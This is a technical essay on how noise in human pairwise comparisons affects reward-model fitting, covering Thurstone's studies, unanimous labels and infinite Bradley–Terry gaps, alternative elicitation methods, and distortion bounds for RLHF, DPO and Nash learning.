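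Two versions of an answer that differ by a comma are a pair with a very small distance. A rater's opinion of an answer may vary from day to day, but the opinions of these two versions vary together, so most of the noise cancels when the rater compares them. Thurstone's correlation r measures how closely the two impressions vary together. Suppose each impression has a standard deviation of 1 and the comma adds 0.05 to the average impression. If the impressions were independent, 51% of choices would favour the version with the comma. With a correlation of 0.9998, the standard deviation of the difference falls from 1.41 to 0.02, and more than 99% of choices favour that version.

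Thurstone also found unequal noise in real data. In *The Method of Paired Comparisons for Social Values*, he asked 266 students which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 19. The fitted standard deviation was 0.44 for seduction, then a criminal offence, and 0.61 for forgery. Seduction came out 0.71 higher on the scale, which predicts that 83% of students would call it the more serious crime, and 82% did. The same distance would have predicted 87% if both crimes had had the smaller standard deviation, and 79% if both had had the larger one.

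A Bradley–Terry reward model has no parameter for how easy two responses are to compare. When raters agree more because the comparison is easy, the model can only represent the extra agreement as a larger reward gap.

### One person's inconsistency and disagreement between people

The noise has two possible sources. One rater may give different answers on different days, or each rater may be consistent but disagree with the others. Thurstone separates these into Case I, in which one observer judges each pair many times, and Case II, in which many observers each judge it once. The formula is the same in both cases. But a group's opinions need not follow a normal distribution, and Thurstone warns against applying the formula to a group split by prejudice for or against some feature. In the study of crimes, Thurstone calls the step from one observer judging repeatedly to a group of 266 people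 a weak point in the argument.

Thurstone encountered this problem in a later study, *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. He asked 239 students which of two nationalities or ethnic groups they would rather associate with. The fitted scale predicted the observed shares to within three percentage points on average. The error was largest, at six points, for preferences about Jews. Thurstone suspected that opinion of Jews had two peaks, since 15% of the students were Jewish and prejudice was common among the rest.

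Preference datasets usually have one judgment per rater, so they mix the two sources. For the hundred raters who all mildly prefer the comma, the maximum-likelihood gap is infinite. Suppose another hundred raters judge two pieces of medical advice, and sixty are convinced that the second piece could kill a patient while forty are convinced that the first could. The gap is then log(60/40), or 0.41, even though all hundred think a life is at stake.

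A gap of 0.41 would be a fair description of a different group, in which every rater finds the choice nearly even and picks the first piece of advice 60% of the time. Asking each rater twice would distinguish the groups, because all the raters in the first group would repeat their answers but only 52% in the second would (0.6² + 0.4²). The answers have to be compared rater by rater, since changes in opposite directions cancel in the overall split. The nationality study repeated 21 of its pairs, and the group's shares moved by only two points on average, but this doesn't show how many students changed their answers.

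In *Time Will Tell*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018) explain that the meaning of the fitted utility depends on the source of the noise. If the noise is one person's inconsistency, the utility describes that person's own preferences. If the noise is disagreement between people, the utility is an average over the population, and a developer has to decide whether that average is worth maximizing.

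### When noisy choices reveal sizes

Noise hides the absolute size of a preference, but it is the only thing in the labels that carries information about relative sizes. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues illustrate this with four patterns of 441 squares each, of which 229, 232, 242 and 248 are black. A person earns one euro for every black square in the pattern they choose. Someone with unlimited time always picks the best pattern, whether the difference is 3 euros or 19, so their choices reveal only the ranking. Someone who has time to look at only four random squares in each pattern, and guesses if the samples have equal numbers of black squares, picks the better pattern about 51% of the time when the difference is 3 euros and about 55% when it is 19.

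Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues prove general results of this kind in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2023). In their setting, an agent receives a reward for each transition between states, and a person compares stretches of the agent's behaviour by their total reward, with later rewards counting for less. They ask which reward functions would fit the person's comparisons with unlimited data.

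Their Theorem 3.8 assumes logistic noise, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Comparisons between all possible stretches then determine the reward of every transition that can occur. They also fix the zero point, because one of the stretches may be empty, with a total reward of zero.

Theorem 3.10 covers a person who always picks the stretch of behavior with the higher total reward. Multiplying all rewards by the same positive number never changes these choices. In some environments, the choices determine the rewards of all possible transitions except for this scale factor. In others, they determine only the order of the rewards and which ones are zero. The environment matters because comparing totals can reveal the relative sizes of rewards, for instance by showing whether two small rewards outweigh a large one. If raters compare one whole answer with another, there are no totals to compare,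 and noiseless choices give only an ordering.

Under Theorem 3.12, the sizes of reward gaps can be recovered without choice noise if the person chooses between lotteries (gambles over different courses of behaviour) and always prefers the one with the higher expected total reward. These preferences determine the total rewards up to an added constant and a positive factor.

Theorem 3.8 fixes the factor too, but only because it takes the amount of noise, s, as given. Doubling both the rewards and s produces the same choices, so if s were unknown, the factor would be undetermined again.

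Skalse and colleagues stress that the result for noisy comparisons relies "very heavily on the precise structure of the decision noise" and on unlimited data. The structure of the noise matters even when preferences are not unanimous. Under logistic noise, the reward gap for a pair with a 99% preference is 4.2 times the gap for a pair with a 75% preference. Under Thurstone's normal noise, it is 3.4 times as large. If the noise in the difference were spread evenly over a fixed range, it would be about twice as large, which is also the ratio of identity preference optimization's targets for the two pairs.

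The second caveat excludes most preference data. With unlimited comparisons, the observed shares equal the true probabilities, and logistic noise with s above zero never produces a probability of exactly 1. So the theorem doesn't cover a deterministic preference or a pair with one label.

### What a unanimous record establishes

A unanimous record still gives some information about the gap. If the true gap is Δ, the higher-reward response wins n comparisons in a row with probability σ(Δ)ⁿ. Gaps that make this probability less than 5% are hard to reconcile with the record, so the smallest gap that makes it at least 5% is a lower limit with 95% confidence. Setting σ(Δ)ⁿ = 0.05 gives the limits below.

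| Wins out of n | Lower limit on the probability | Lower limit on Δ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 0.05 | −2.94 |
| 3 of 3 | 0.37 | −0.54 |
| 5 of 5 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| 10 of 10 | 0.74 | 1.05 |
| 100 of 100 | 0.970 | 3.49 |
| 1,000 of 1,000 | 0.997 | 5.81 |

A single win is consistent with a response that would lose 19 comparisons out of 20. At this level of confidence, it takes at least five wins in a row to put the lower limit on the reward gap above zero and so establish which response most raters prefer. For large n the lower limit is close to log(n/3), so each tenfold increase in the number of raters adds about 2.3 to it, but no number of wins sets an upper limit.

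These limits assume that the labels are independent and come from the population the developer cares about. Ten labels from one rater would show only that this rater is consistent. The limits also fail if the developer first searches a large dataset for unanimous pairs. Among 10,000 pairs with a true probability of 0.7 and ten labels each, about 280 would be unanimous by chance. Each would have a lower limit of 1.05, although the true gap is 0.85.

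Even a correct limit on the utility difference is in units of the choice noise, s. A hundred wins out of a hundred show that the difference is at least 3.49 times s. If s could be arbitrarily small, as it could be for the comma, the wins show only that the difference is greater than zero.

### Strong preference or unanswered question

The infinite gap can be read as an exaggerated estimate of a strong preference, and Thurstone's work gives this reading some support. In the study of crimes, Thurstone argues that if 90% of people call A worse than B but only 55% call B worse than C, then A is further from B than B is from C, and that common sense would agree. In the nationality study, Thurstone takes a wide spread of scale values as a sign that a group's preferences are strong and uniform. Inferring strength from agreement would be sound if every pair had the same noise scale, because raters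 who care more would then dissent less often.

The reward gap depends on noise as well as utility. Suppose the utility difference stays at 0.5 while raters begin to read more carefully, so that the noise scale s falls from 1 to 0.1. The share who pick the better response rises from 62% to 99.3%, and the gap rises from 0.5 to 5, although no rater's preference has become stronger. The gap can therefore be used to compare preference strength only between pairs with similar noise.

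The alternative is that the infinite gap means the data can't determine the gap's size. Thurstone's practice fits this interpretation better. In the nationality study, Thurstone dropped every share above 97% or below 3% as too unreliable, and found the distance between widely separated nationalities by adding up the distances between neighbours in the ranking. Thurstone also wrote that too many shares of 0% and 100% make satisfactory scaling impossible. A developer with two responses per prompt has no intermediate responses to use and would have to drop nearly the whole dataset.

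Dropping a unanimous pair also discards evidence about which response has the higher utility. If the preference really is deterministic, that evidence is stronger than any majority could provide. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues point out that "nothing can be learned about preferences" from choices without assumptions about the distribution of the noise. For example, suppose a rater's perceived difference between x and y is +1 on 90% of occasions and −20 on the rest. The rater picks x 90% of the time, but the average difference is −1.1, in favour of y. If the true probability of picking x is 1, every perceived difference favours x, so the average must too.

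Enough unanimous labels therefore do establish the direction of the preference, and the second reading is right only about its size. A developer who replaces the infinite gap with a finite one still has not learned the size. The table applies four of the earlier estimates to a hundred raters in each of three cases. For identity preference optimization, it gives the implicit reward gap βh.

| Method | Comma, 100 to 0 | Correct diagnosis, 100 to 0 | Medical advice, 60 to 40 |
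|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | infinite | infinite | 0.41 |
| Identity preference optimization | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Label smoothing, ε = 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.20 | 0.32 |
| One pseudo-win on each side | 4.62 | 4.62 | 0.40 |

The comma and the diagnosis have identical records, so each of the four methods gives them the same reward gap, which is at least five times as large as the gap for the medical advice. Even a well-chosen prior on the reward gap is only a prior on the ratio of the utility difference to s.

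This objection applies less to identity preference optimization, which aims only at the share of raters who prefer a response. Its finite gap does not measure how much those raters care.

### Ratings

A developer needs another kind of data to measure how much raters care. The easiest kind to collect is a rating of how much better the preferred response is, using interfaces like those Lambert describes. A hundred raters could all mark the comma "slightly better" and the diagnosis "much better", so ratings can distinguish two unanimous pairs.

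However, the numbers assigned to the marks are a convention. If "slightly better" counts as 1 and "much better" as 4, no preference can be recorded as more than four times as strong as a slight one, although a rater might think a dangerous diagnosis is thousands of times worse than a missing comma. Averaging ratings also assumes that different raters mean the same thing by the same mark.

Some evidence suggests that ratings and choices reflect a common quantity. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a 1937 study of favourite colours by John Dashiell, in which people chose more consistently between two colours when they had rated them further apart. But we should expect this agreement only where the noise is similar across pairs. For the comma, the consistency of the choices is unlikely to match the difference in ratings.

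### Lotteries

A lottery can compare the comma and the diagnosis on one scale. Offer a rater a choice between two options:

- the correct answer without the comma, for certain
- the correct answer with the comma, but with a probability q of getting the dangerous diagnosis instead.

If a rater maximizes expected utility and is indifferent at some value of q, the utility of the comma is exactly q times the difference in utility between the correct answer with the comma and the dangerous diagnosis. If the rater accepts the gamble at one in a million but refuses it at one in ten thousand, the ratio of the comma's utility to that difference lies between those two numbers. This method doesn't need noise, so even if all hundred raters made the same choices, we could still infer that the comma matters far less than avoiding the dangerous diagnosis.

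The method assumes that people weigh outcomes by their probabilities. As Helzner recounts, experiments since the 1950s have found choices that are hard to reconcile with this assumption, such as those in the Allais paradox. Asking about the comma also requires very small probabilities, which are hard to judge. Since each rater's answers give only ratios, combining raters also requires deciding how to compare their scales.

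Learning utilities from lotteries may also take a lot of data. Helzner simulated a decision-maker choosing between options whose probabilities it had to judge for itself, then replaced some of these choices with lotteries with stated probabilities. The lotteries made the utilities identifiable in principle, but with the same total number of choices, they reduced the uncertainty about the utilities by less than 1%. Lotteries designed to reduce this uncertainty might do better.

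The answer can depend on how the developer asks. Instead of offering choices, an experimenter can ask people to state the value that would make two options equally good. O'Donoghue, Sprenger and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise*, tested whether stable preferences could explain both kinds of response. Using only the share of people who favoured the safer option, they found that 80–90% of experiments were consistent with stable preferences. But in 84 groups of data where the same people had given both kinds of response, they rejected stable preferences roughly 80% of the time, assuming that tastes and noise follow a joint normal distribution. Choices implied more caution than stated values in about half of the groups and less in the other half, so a developer could not correct for this with a single adjustment. They add that the rejections may reflect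 a wrong assumption about noise or about how people differ, rather than unstable preferences.

### Response times and deadlines

A developer could also record how long each choice takes. People usually decide faster when one option is much better, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues build this into a random utility model by assuming that response time falls as the perceived difference in utility grows. Because response time depends on the difference itself rather than its ratio to the noise, it can help the developer compare pairs with different noise scales.

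They show which response time to use when the noise is symmetric. Suppose z beats x with probability p, and the average perceived difference is m. By symmetry, differences above 2m and differences below zero each occur with probability 1 − p. So the fastest fraction (1 − p)/p of the choices of z come from differences above 2m. The response time at that percentile corresponds to a difference of 2m, and a shorter time there means a stronger preference. The percentile is the 33rd at p = 0.75 and the 11th at p = 0.9.

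For a unanimous pair, the estimate of p is 1 and the percentile is zero. The measure then depends on the single fastest response, which might come from a rater who clicked without reading. Response times are therefore least reliable for the same pairs whose choices give no information about the size of the reward gap.

Giving raters a deadline avoids this by adding noise. In the model of Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues, less time to decide means a larger s for every option, while the utilities stay the same. With a few seconds per pair, some raters would choose the worse response, and the gaps would become finite. The ratios between gaps would then show the relative strength of the preferences, if hurrying affects all pairs equally. Under the model, the order of the gaps is the same at every deadline after allowing for any initial bias, so a developer could test the model by comparing two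 deadlines.

Both methods assume that a slow or mistaken choice reflects a small difference in utility. With long texts, such a choice may reflect only how long it takes to find where the texts differ. Moving a dangerous sentence from the first line of an answer to the last would slow raters down and cause more mistakes under a deadline, but the advice would be just as dangerous.

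## Combining the preferences of many people

A developer who fits one reward scale to many people's choices combines their preferences. The noise scale s also affects whose preferences count, because it determines how much more a strong preference counts than a weak one.

### A mild majority against an intense minority

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and their utilities all lie between 0 and 1. Sixty people prefer A by 0.05, and forty prefer B by 0.9. B has the higher average utility, by 0.4 × 0.9 − 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.33. With logistic noise in each person's choices, A wins a share of the comparisons equal to

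0.6 · σ(0.05/s) + 0.4 · σ(−0.9/s).

The same people also compare C and D, two responses to a different prompt, and everyone prefers C by 0.01. The table shows the Bradley–Terry gaps that best fit unlimited comparisons.

| 1/s | Share won by A | Gap of B over A | Gap of C over D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 37% | 0.52 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 55% | −0.22 | 0.50 |
| No noise | 60% | −0.41 | infinite |

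At 1/s = 1, the gap of B over A is 31 times the gap of C over D, close to the true ratio of 33 between the differences in average utility. The logistic curve is nearly straight around zero, so a person who cares 18 times as much shifts the share of wins about 17 times as far. At 1/s = 10, the forty already choose B almost every time, and less noise can hardly change that. The sixty choose A more consistently as the noise falls, until, without noise, each person counts equally however much they care. A wins most of the comparisons once 1/s exceeds about 32.

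Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a college-admissions chatbot with this problem. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps the majority slightly but badly hurts the students who need the money.

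The infinite gap causes a further problem when prompts share parameters or a limited KL budget, so that training has to trade one prompt against another. Suppose C and D differ only by a comma, so nobody ever misjudges them, while 1/s = 1 for the choice between A and B. Suppose also that a policy change moves 1% of the probability from D to C on the first prompt and 50% from B to A on the second. This raises average utility by 0.0001 on the first prompt and lowers it by 0.165 on the second. The change still increases the expected fitted reward, because 1% of an infinite gap is larger than half of any finite one. Identity preference optimization would not make this change. If both responses to each prompt are equally common as opponents, the change raises the win rate by 0.005 on the first prompt and lowers it by 0.038 on the second.

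Keeping only the majority's choice on each pair is common, according to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026). Doing so makes every pair unanimous. The gap between A and B then becomes infinite, in favour of B at 1/s = 10 and in favour of A at 1/s = 50.

The table also assumes that everyone has the same noise scale. If the sixty read more carefully, so that 1/s is 100 for them and 1 for the forty, A wins 71% of the comparisons although nobody's utilities have changed. Someone with a mild preference could gain the same extra influence by always choosing A on purpose. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the fitted rewards.

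### The unavoidable loss

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how much average utility such methods can lose. A method's distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method obtains, in the worst case over populations and with unlimited data. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 5 means the method can obtain as little as a fifth of what was possible. Their formulas use β for 1/s, which is unrelated to the KL weight.

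They prove that if each person makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(1/(2s)) · (1 + e^(−1/s)) / (1 − e^(−1/s)).

This lower bound is about 1.08 at 1/s = 1, 2.53 at 1/s = 5 and 5.00 at 1/s = 10. It arises because the logistic curve flattens as preferences get stronger. A tiny preference of size ε moves a person's choice probability away from one half by about ε/(4s). At that rate, a preference of size 1 would move the probability by 1/(4s), but it moves only σ(1/s) − ½. Dividing 1/(4s) by σ(1/s) − ½ gives the formula.

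The proof constructs a population where this flattening makes the best response impossible to identify. At 1/s = 10, for example, about 4.8% of people could have a utility of 1 for one special response and 0 for all the others. Everyone else has a utility of 0 for the special response and 0.01 for each of the others. The two groups' preferences cancel out, so every pair of responses splits evenly. The special response has an average utility of 0.048, five times that of any other, but nobody can tell from the records which response it is. With a thousand responses to choose from, a method can do no better than guess, and it obtains about a fifth of the best average utility.

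Two comparisons per person could reveal the special response, because the people who love it choose it both times. If each person's answers are independent given their utilities, it wins both comparisons against two other responses 26.2% of the time, compared with 25% for any other response. Halpern and colleagues report that, under mild conditions, two comparisons per person can identify the mix of preferences in a population. But the developer needs a method that tracks which answers came from the same person. Gölz and colleagues show that their lower bound still applies to RLHF and other standard methods, which ignore this information.

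### Reward models, DPO and Nash learning

Some methods do worse than the lower bound. Gölz and colleagues compare RLHF and DPO with Nash learning from human feedback, which does not fit rewards. Nash learning looks for a policy whose responses people prefer at least half the time, on average, to those of any other policy within the KL limit. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, because neither of two competing policies could gain by changing. In the unanimous cycle where a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, Nash learning without a KL limit gives each response a probability of one third.

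| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | At least the lower bound | At least the lower bound |
| RLHF and DPO | Above the lower bound, at most its square | Can grow exponentially with 1/s |
| Nash learning | Equal to the lower bound | Equal to the lower bound |

At 1/s = 10, the formulas give RLHF and DPO a distortion between 8.0 and 25 without a KL limit, compared with 5.0 for Nash learning. The upper bound of 25 assumes that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently from the same distribution. Despite its finite reward gap, identity preference optimization has the same distortion as RLHF and DPO without a KL limit, because all three then choose the response with the highest win rate.

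The proof for Nash learning is short. If a person has utility u for one response and v for another, both between 0 and 1, the flattening of the curve implies that

σ((u − v)/s) − ½ ≤ u/(4s) − v · (σ(1/s) − ½).

Let u be the utility of a response from Nash learning's policy, and v the utility of a response from the policy with the best average utility. Nash learning's policy wins at least half of these comparisons, so the left-hand side is at least zero on average. The right-hand side must then also be at least zero on average, so the best average utility is at most (1/(4s)) / (σ(1/s) − ½) times Nash learning's average utility, which matches the lower bound.

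RLHF never makes this direct comparison. A response's reward depends on how often it beats all the responses in the data, so two responses may get their ranking almost entirely from comparisons with a third. Gölz and colleagues use this to construct the exponential case. The following version has 1/s = 10:

| Group | Utility of X | Utility of Y | Utility of Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.045% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
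| Everyone else | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |

People choose X over Y 73% of the time, and the average utility of X is about 220 times that of Y. Both nearly always lose to Z, but Y beats Z about 5 times in 10,000 and X only 3.5 times. If more than about 99.94% of the responses in the data are copies of Z, these rare wins decide the ranking, and Y gets a higher reward than X. This would do no harm without a KL limit, because RLHF would produce Z, the best response. But if the reference policy almost never produces Z, a tight KL limit leaves only X and Y, and RLHF produces Y, while Nash learning would produce X.

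The loss has no upper limit if the developer can choose which pairs people compare. Suppose that 1/s = 5 and a response gives everyone a utility of 0.333. A second response gives two thirds of people about 0.49 and the rest nothing. It wins 51% of comparisons with the first, although it lowers average utility to 0.325. Gölz and colleagues build a chain of responses by repeating this step many times, each time taking everything from the best-off third and giving a little less than half of it to each of the other two thirds. If nearly all the comparisons are between consecutive responses, the fitted rewards rise along the chain while average utility falls towards zero.

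### How likely the worst cases are

In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF against the exponential result. They analyse a version that clips the fitted rewards, which also rules out infinite gaps. In a representative case, its distortion grows roughly as B/s, where B is the most that any response's log-probability can differ between the comparison data and the reference policy. When the two distributions are identical, RLHF's distortion matches the lower bound up to a constant factor. The example with X, Y and Z depends on an extreme mismatch, since Z makes up nearly all of the data and almost none of the reference policy's output.

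A developer can avoid the mismatch by collecting comparisons of responses generated by the reference policy. Reusing responses from other models, as in the OLMo 3 pairs, creates a mismatch. The plain-language summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, but the mismatch may often be extreme for long texts. If one model makes each token 1.5 times as likely as the other does, the log-probabilities of a 100-token response differ by about 40.

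All these methods give everyone the same policy. In the population with A and B, a developer who could tell the groups apart would give A to the sixty and B to the forty, and everyone would get the response they prefer. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to this case by using information about each user, such as their settings. For any list of groups, including overlapping ones, the method matches the lower bound within every group, and its distortion approaches 1 in a group whose members share a favourite response. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person, the average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. If the available information is unrelated to people's preferences, the lower bound is the same as before.

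### What the distortion results leave out

Gölz and colleagues assume that every response wins at least one comparison against every other. This guarantees finite fitted rewards, so their results for RLHF and DPO don't cover the infinite gap. With s above zero and unlimited comparisons, the assumption is eventually met, but this can take a long time. If everyone prefers one response by the full range of 1 and 1/s = 10, the other wins only about once in 22,000 comparisons. Data with one label per pair never satisfy the assumption. Nash learning can still be computed when the assumption fails, because it uses shares of wins, although a share based on one label is unreliable.

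Extending the guarantee to deterministic preferences would not help either, because the lower bound grows without limit as mistakes disappear. Gölz and colleagues suggest that a person might choose their least favourite response over their favourite 1% of the time, which gives 1/s = 4.6 and a lower bound of 2.34. They consider this bound quite reasonable. If people made this mistake only 0.1% of the time, the bound would be 3.46, and at 1/s = 50 it is 25. Nash learning and RLHF would both choose A over B there, because A wins 55% of the comparisons.

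The analysis also assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone has the same noise scale. These assumptions allow comparisons between different people's utilities, but they can't be confirmed from single comparisons. The distortion also depends on where zero is set on the utility scale. If each person in the population with A and B gives their less preferred response a utility of 0, the average utilities are 0.03 for A and 0.36 for B, so always choosing A achieves a twelfth of the best average. Adding 0.1 to every utility would change nobody's choices, but always choosing A would then achieve more than a quarter of the best average.

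### Unanimity and average utility

A defender of the infinite gap can reject average utility as the standard. Halpern and colleagues say that a method satisfies unanimity if, whenever everyone prefers one response to another, it gives the preferred response a higher reward. They regard this as a minimal requirement, which every standard voting rule meets, and argue that a method that violates it ignores "the strongest possible consensus signal". The ordinal defence of the infinite gap for a single pair is similar. Unanimity also doesn't require comparing one person's utilities with another's, so it avoids the assumptions about a common range and noise scale.

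If everyone prefers C to D, both standards rank C higher, because C also has the higher average utility, even if the difference is only 0.01. Any positive gap between C and D satisfies unanimity. The standards conflict only when a unanimous preference takes priority over other preferences, as in the change that moved 1% of the probability from D to C and 50% from B to A. That change lowers average utility, and unanimity doesn't require it, because the forty people who strongly prefer B would be much worse off and would object to the change as a whole.

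A defender could argue for the stronger principle that whatever everyone agrees on should come before anything they dispute. This would justify an infinite gap, but the priority would depend on a single vote. If one person in a hundred preferred D, the gap without noise would fall from infinity to 4.60, and C over D would lose its absolute priority. With only a few labels, people can also appear unanimous by chance, and the infinite gap would then give priority to a preference they dispute.

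Reward models can also violate unanimity. Halpern and colleagues explain that a Bradley–Terry model with a separate reward for each response satisfies unanimity, but that one with shared weights may not. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of how detailed and how warm a response is. Sixty people gain 0.5 from each unit of detail and lose 0.1 from each unit of warmth, while forty others gain 0.5 from warmth and lose 0.1 from detail. Nearly all the comparisons are between responses that differ by one unit of one quality, and people always choose the response they prefer. When the responses differ in detail, 60% choose the more detailed one, and when they differ in warmth, 40% choose the warmer one, so the fitted weights are 0.41 for detail and −0.41 for warmth.

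Suppose one response has one more unit of detail and two more units of warmth than another. The sixty prefer it by 0.3 and the forty by 0.9, yet its fitted reward is lower by 0.41. The model therefore violates unanimity and also lowers average utility. Halpern and colleagues cite a proof that such failures can occur with a broad family of losses, including the logistic and hinge losses.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that many of these losses respect unanimity in the linear case if the comparisons cover all combinations of qualities evenly and people's tastes are not all identical. The example fails the coverage condition because almost no comparison varies detail and warmth together. If a third of the comparisons were between responses like the last two, and the rest were split equally between detail and warmth, the fitted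 gap would be finite, at about 2.0 in favour of the response that everyone prefers.
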